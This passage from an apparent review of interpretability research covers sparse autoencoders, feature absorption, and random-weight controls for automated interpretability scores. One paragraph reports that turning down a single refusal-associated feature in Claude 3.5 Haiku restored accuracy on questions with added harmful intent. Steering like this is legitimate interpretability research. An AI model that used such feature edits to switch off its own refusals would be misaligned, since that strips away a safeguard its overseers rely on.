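Limiting the number of active units therefore helped much more than adding units. However, the test sampled active examples in proportion to their activation, so strong activations counted most. A unit could score well and still respond to other things when its activation was weak.

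### Finding features after training

Researchers can also leave the network as it is and look for better units afterwards with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ from a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

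Training reduces the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ while keeping most of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero, either by penalizing the sum of the activations or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. If the network stores rare features in overlapping directions (superposition), this sparsity should help to recover them, because only a few of those features are active at a time.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a version of BERT that sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for each token into 6,144 features, eight of which are active at a time. They found features for sports statistics, hostages, Nintendo game consoles and emotions about the economy.

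One feature activated most strongly on words like "bombs" and "weapons" in stories about nuclear weapons. Its weaker activations included "troops", "threat" and "operation" in stories about other conflicts. Another feature activated most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on space probes, *Star Trek* and a sentence about someone being "shuttled" away from neglect. The nuclear feature could have one broad meaning, such as international conflict. A single meaning is harder to find for the shuttle feature, which seems to respond to both the topic of space and the word "shuttle".

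Kerrigan and colleagues say that this is common but do not report how many features behave this way. They also asked five doctoral students who study interpretability to explore the classifier for 30 minutes each. The students liked the tool, but some found features that they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own text. This is partly because a token's activations in BERT, unlike a filter's in Kim's network, depend on the rest of the story, so copying a short excerpt into the test box can give different results.

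A sparse autoencoder can also create errors of its own. Shi and colleagues explain one, called absorption, using a feature that is active only when a more general one is. Suppose one feature detects the word "short" and another detects words that start with S. If both have an activation of 1 on "short", the total activation is 2. If the "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter, the general feature is not needed there, and the total is 1. The penalty on activations therefore favors turning off the general feature on "short".

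Shi and colleagues report an example of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 points in raw score, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35%, though only for this spelling task. The S feature's top examples would all still begin with S, so they would not show that it misses some S words.

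Making an autoencoder larger does not solve this. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of more than 200 autoencoders. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved the scores of automatic descriptions for every design, but it worsened absorption for all but one, which trains smaller sets of features inside larger ones.

Some concepts may also not fit the idea that each feature has one meaning. Language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. An autoencoder may cover such a shape with many features that each respond to a small part of it. To represent years, most of the autoencoders in one study learned some features for particular decades and others for particular last digits. Each of these features may be consistent, but no single one covers all years.

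The best evidence for single features comes from cases where changing one has a large and predictable effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% after the researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Turning down a single feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The feature therefore mattered for these questions, but the result doesn't show what else it affects.

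### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

Most of this evidence relies on how well a description predicts a feature's activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether that score would be any lower for a network that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

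- the trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred

They trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of activations from each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated it.

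The trained model and the three randomised versions had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the small models. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

A random network can score well because it still treats the same token in the same way each time. Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one token or very few. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This feature is easy to predict, but it detects a string of letters whose meaning varies. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. One in the largest model was described as detecting words about economic development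 and business. A simple measure of how many tokens activate a feature showed this difference, but the average scores did not.

Other comparisons show large differences between trained and random models, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Shi and colleagues describe a study of language models trained on chess games, where the researchers knew the true position of every piece. Autoencoder features from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a model with random weights.

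*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar contrast for ordinary language models. It looks for features directly in the models' own dimensions, without an autoencoder, and repeats the search with random weights:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Features that scored at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
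| Gemma 3 4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A second search, which did not start from known concepts, found only one candidate in the three random models. Its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "installed", which have no obvious connection. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between embeddings that the random weights preserve. These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues if random networks preserve single tokens well but do not form broader concepts.

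A high score can also come from the autoencoder itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for normal autoencoders.

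The directions could change more than "slightly" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so autoencoders restricted in this way can still learn a good deal. Shi and colleagues add that the parts that were not fixed continued to train, and that a random-direction autoencoder did much worse in another study, which tested control over a specific behaviour.

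Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were far rarer than others, as is realistic, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding most of the features it was built from.

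### An untrained control for text filters

The same control would be easy to run on a text classifier, and it matters because embeddings can make a random filter look consistent. If we draw a filter's weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the correlation between two words' slot scores equals the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Suppose "great" and "excellent" have a similarity of 0.7 and embeddings of equal length. If "great" scores three standard deviations above the mean in some slot, "excellent" will score 2.1 standard deviations above it on average. The top phrases of an untrained filter may therefore contain a family of similar words, and someone could give the filter a sensible name.

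The most useful control would keep the trained network's embeddings and replace only the filter weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. Researchers would then choose thresholds, collect phrases and write labels as they do for the trained filters. If 80% of trained filters and 70% of random ones received a label that still fit new text, most of the apparent consistency would come from the embeddings. Marzban and Crick replaced their first layer with random weights, but they did not examine the phrases that the random filters selected.

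Filters that separate similar words would be stronger evidence of learning than filters that group them. A random filter will usually give "good" and "bad" similar scores because their word2vec embeddings are so close. A trained filter that scores "good" high and "bad" low has learned a distinction that is not obvious in the embeddings. This holds only if the embeddings stay fixed during training. Otherwise training can move "good" and "bad" apart, and even a random filter may appear to have learned the difference.
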